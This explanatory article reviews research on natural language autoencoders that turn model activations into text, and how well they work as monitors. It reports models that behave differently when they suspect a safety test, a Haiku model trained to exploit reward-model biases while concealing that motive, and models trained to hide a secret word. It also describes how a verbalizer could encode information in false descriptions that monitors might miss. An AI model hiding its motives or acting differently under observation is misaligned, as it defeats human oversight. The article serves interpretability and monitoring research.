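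The calculation is rough because the scale of the rewards changes during training, but it shows that the penalty protects readability much better than truth. Under the warm-started model, a false sentence in fluent English may be almost as likely as a true one.

Anthropic's team also looked for hidden codes in the descriptions. They paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their bullet points and translated them into French, and each change reduced the FVE only slightly. These changes would have broken a code based on word choice or order. The team still thinks enough optimization would probably produce a hidden code.

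### Steering the model with an edited description

One test of the descriptions used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two outputs, and added a multiple of it to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break.

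This worked about half the time. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some lines were garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". So a direction derived from the description influences the rhyme, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", and the difference may just have promoted that word.

A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random direction. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

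Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which adding the direction works like telling the model that even numbers are penalized. The model would respond to that whether or not the original description was accurate. Both steering experiments are therefore better evidence that the reconstructor can turn English into meaningful activations than that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly.

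The language-switching case is more convincing because the evidence came from outside the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, and often before the message contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

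### Unspoken suspicions of being tested

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a safety test, and they don't always mention that they recognize it. To look for unspoken suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as suspicious if an automatic grader found a sign of suspicion in any of the 50 descriptions.

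Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive behaviour in coding, although the model never voiced suspicion there. The rate was 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in real conversations. It changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model towards or away from suspicion.

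The researchers acknowledge that the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. Counting a transcript if any of 50 descriptions shows suspicion also magnifies rare errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly showed suspicion, independently of the others, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The real rate may be similar, since the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests.

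The NLA can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it, probably because the NLA was applied to only 50 tokens of a very long response.

The comparisons do show that the descriptions respond to some real difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that the descriptions could be responding to the prompt's artificial style or benchmark format, without the model having any belief about being tested. The realism edits and the steering don't rule this out, because both might also change how the model represents artificiality.

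### Finding a hidden motive

The auditing test is closer to the practical purpose of these explanations. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then taught it to exploit many of these biases without admitting it. Another language model served as the auditing agent and had to discover that the trained model's odd habits came from its knowledge of reward-model biases.

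According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases.

The NLA's own training data did not include the invented documents, but its two models started as copies of the model under investigation, which had already been trained on them. The verbalizer could have recognized the chocolate from the activation and added the connection to reward models from what it had learned in that earlier training. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to find the motive, but it matters a lot if the description is supposed to show what the original model was computing when it wrote the recipe. *On the Monitorability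 of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which explanations drew on the verbalizer's processing instead of the monitored model's.

### True themes and invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the passage did not mention. It also wrongly attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt with the rhyming couplet. Claims about a passage's theme were correct 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named people, places and things, and 24% for finer details.

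The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes. They also trust a claim more when it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, because true claims recur more often than false ones.

If false claims made reconstruction worse, training should gradually remove them. To test this, the researchers deleted individual claims and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging a particular claim. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one.

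The last finding suggests why false claims persist. A false reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* still lets the reconstructor infer that the passage concerns Korean history. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reward depends on how closely the reconstructor can reproduce the activation from a description, and that true claims earn more only because they usually lead to a closer reconstruction. Consistent with this, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout Anthropic's training.

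The deletion test covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check, and not claims about the model's own thinking, such as whether it was trying to mislead a grader. Šekrst and Geld illustrate the difference with an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" as part of the model's decision to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, the part about softening bad news could be missing or wrong without reducing the reward.

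### A useless sentence about Carthage

The verbalizer starts by imitating Claude. To test how much of what it learns from Claude survives further training, other researchers changed the warm-start summaries for Qwen2.5-7B in 2026. They used Anthropic's published code, but with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their control, with ordinary summaries, reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75 on the larger dataset.

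First, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps.

They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. This took slightly longer to remove. Carthage appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, it appeared in 2 of 1,000, and neither expressed affection for the city (for example, a mention of Carthage College).

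Reassuringly, these results show that the reward removes opinions unrelated to the activation. But the Carthage sentence was easy to remove because it was the same in every description, so it gave the reconstructor no information, and it took up space in a description limited to 150 tokens. A false statement that varies with the text can carry information, so it may be harder to remove.

### A verbalizer trained on false statements

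In the most important experiment, Claude had to write statements that were related to each text but false. For an advertisement about a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude still included some accurate details, and in particular it nearly always quoted the last word or fragment of the text correctly.

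The researchers measured how many claims were "plausible", which they defined as objectively true of the text. For a passage about greyhounds, for example, the claim that it is about dogs is plausible. The word usually means convincing to a person. Plausibility in the researchers' sense also differs from faithfulness, because a claim can be true of a text without describing how the model processed it. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims on 1,000 new texts and could give partial credit.

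| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false warm start put the NLA far behind at first, but reinforcement learning closed nearly the whole gap in FVE. This did not make the descriptions true, since 99.3% of the claims were still implausible at the end. The control's result is almost as troubling, because training improved its reconstructions while its share of plausible claims fell by nearly two thirds.

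The final descriptions look more alike than one would expect from the percentages. For example, one test passage about strength exercises broke off mid-word, at "exer". The control described marketing for exercise equipment for elderly and disabled people. The NLA with the false start described a book about designing exercise programmes. Both had roughly the right topic and the right final fragment but invented most of the rest.

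### Why false descriptions can reconstruct well

The researchers offer two possible reasons. One is that the correct last word accounts for most of the reconstruction quality. NLA descriptions for the open models usually have three paragraphs, and the last concerns the token itself, as Lin and Chanin (2026) also observed in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. Earlier tests showed that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two hardly affects it. When the Qwen researchers trained an NLA with only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, it reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the control's 0.70.

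The other possibility is that the false claims follow patterns that the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about textiles and Japanese potters for texts about flour, the reconstructor can infer the topic from the invention. This would be encoding, since the reconstructor would be using features of the description that are not true of the text. Paraphrasing the description would not expose this, because the paraphrase would keep the false claims.

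There is a mathematical reason why the reward allows this. For each description, the best possible reconstructor outputs the average of all the activations that receive that description. Its error is therefore

E‖h − E[h | z]‖².

How well activations can be reconstructed depends only on which activations share a description, not on what the words mean. If a verbalizer wrote "dogs" for every passage about baking and "bread" for every passage about dogs, a reconstructor that had learned the swap would reconstruct the activations exactly as well as one given accurate descriptions.

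A real reconstructor is built from a language model already trained on English, which probably explains why false statements did so much worse at the start, with an FVE of 0.33 against 0.61 for true ones. But the reconstructor keeps learning, and by the end the gap had shrunk to 0.02. A frozen reconstructor that could interpret only ordinary English might preserve more of the gap, though the verbalizer could still exploit its mistakes.

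### A better verbalizer with a lower score

Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either Qwen2.5-7B version, but its claims were true far more often. Even its finest details were correct about three times as often as the claims of the Qwen control. In Anthropic's own experiments, the Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained useful information.

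These comparisons are limited because different models have different activations, so an FVE of 0.61 for one isn't necessarily a worse result than 0.70 for another. The two groups also used different judges and methods for counting claims. The comparison between the two Qwen versions is stronger evidence because they had the same model, training procedure and judge, and differed only in the warm start. Their final FVEs were nearly equal, but the share of plausible claims was eleven times as high for one as for the other.

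That experiment used one small, fairly old model and a small dataset. A larger verbalizer might be better at recognizing what an activation represents, which might make a false start harder to sustain. The high rate of false details in the Opus descriptions suggests that scale alone doesn't solve the problem, but these results don't show how a false start would affect a model of that size.

The Opus results show that an NLA's descriptions can be useful. The evidence for those descriptions comes from checks outside the training objective, such as the discovery of the mistranslated examples. The Qwen results show that a high FVE is not a reason to believe an NLA's descriptions.

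### When more training stops helping

In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments on Qwen3-8B, every measure of usefulness improved in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, some continued to improve while others levelled off or got worse, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising.

The descriptions got worse at revealing the historical period in which a book's author wrote, and at mentioning a plausible method when Qwen answered a mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may help an auditor but contribute little to reconstruction, so the verbalizer eventually uses the space for something else. The same problem arose in the invented example where a suspicion accounted for 1% of the variance.

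The descriptions were still informative. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging an author's age, native language or historical period from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This suggests the NLA brought out knowledge that the model had but couldn't easily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage may be limited to weaker models.

The descriptions were less helpful for explaining why the model had given a particular answer. In one test, a judge read descriptions of Qwen's activations and had to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Its performance did not improve after the first 100 steps, and none of the changes to the method clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing relate this to Karvonen and colleagues' finding that tools for reading activations, including NLAs, didn't help observers predict the effects of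 edits to a prompt. A single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done if the prompt had been different.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. For most models trained to conceal a secret word, the description revealed the word. NLAs were worse than the best existing methods at detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training.

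### Adding a reward for true claims

If reconstruction doesn't favour truth, one remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing did this by adding a judge that read the original text and several possible continuations, then scored each description for accuracy. Using this reward throughout training reduced false claims, but mainly by making the descriptions vague. For example, one description of a notice about a university's Korean language programme had included a made-up organization at Berkeley and a made-up club in Chicago. After training with the judge, the description mentioned only an academic event, "likely" at a university.

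Using the judge for just the last 50 steps worked much better. Compared with the checkpoint from which this phase started, accuracy improved substantially and vagueness increased only from 3.2 to 3.6. The one clear drawback was that the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

The judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. It was told to ignore claims about the model's inner state, so these neither earned nor lost reward. A verbalizer could therefore become much more accurate about Korean language programmes, for example, without becoming any more accurate about the model's intentions. Readers might then trust its claims about intentions more, because the claims they could check would be right.

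### Use in monitoring

NLAs take a lot of compute to run. Anthropic's version writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Averaging neighbouring activations before describing them reduces the compute needed, but how well it works depends on the information being sought. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging helped to reveal that Qwen had made up a fact, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the made-up passage. Averaging made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's response.

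Despite these problems, Anthropic has reasons to use such tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read in the chain of thought. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
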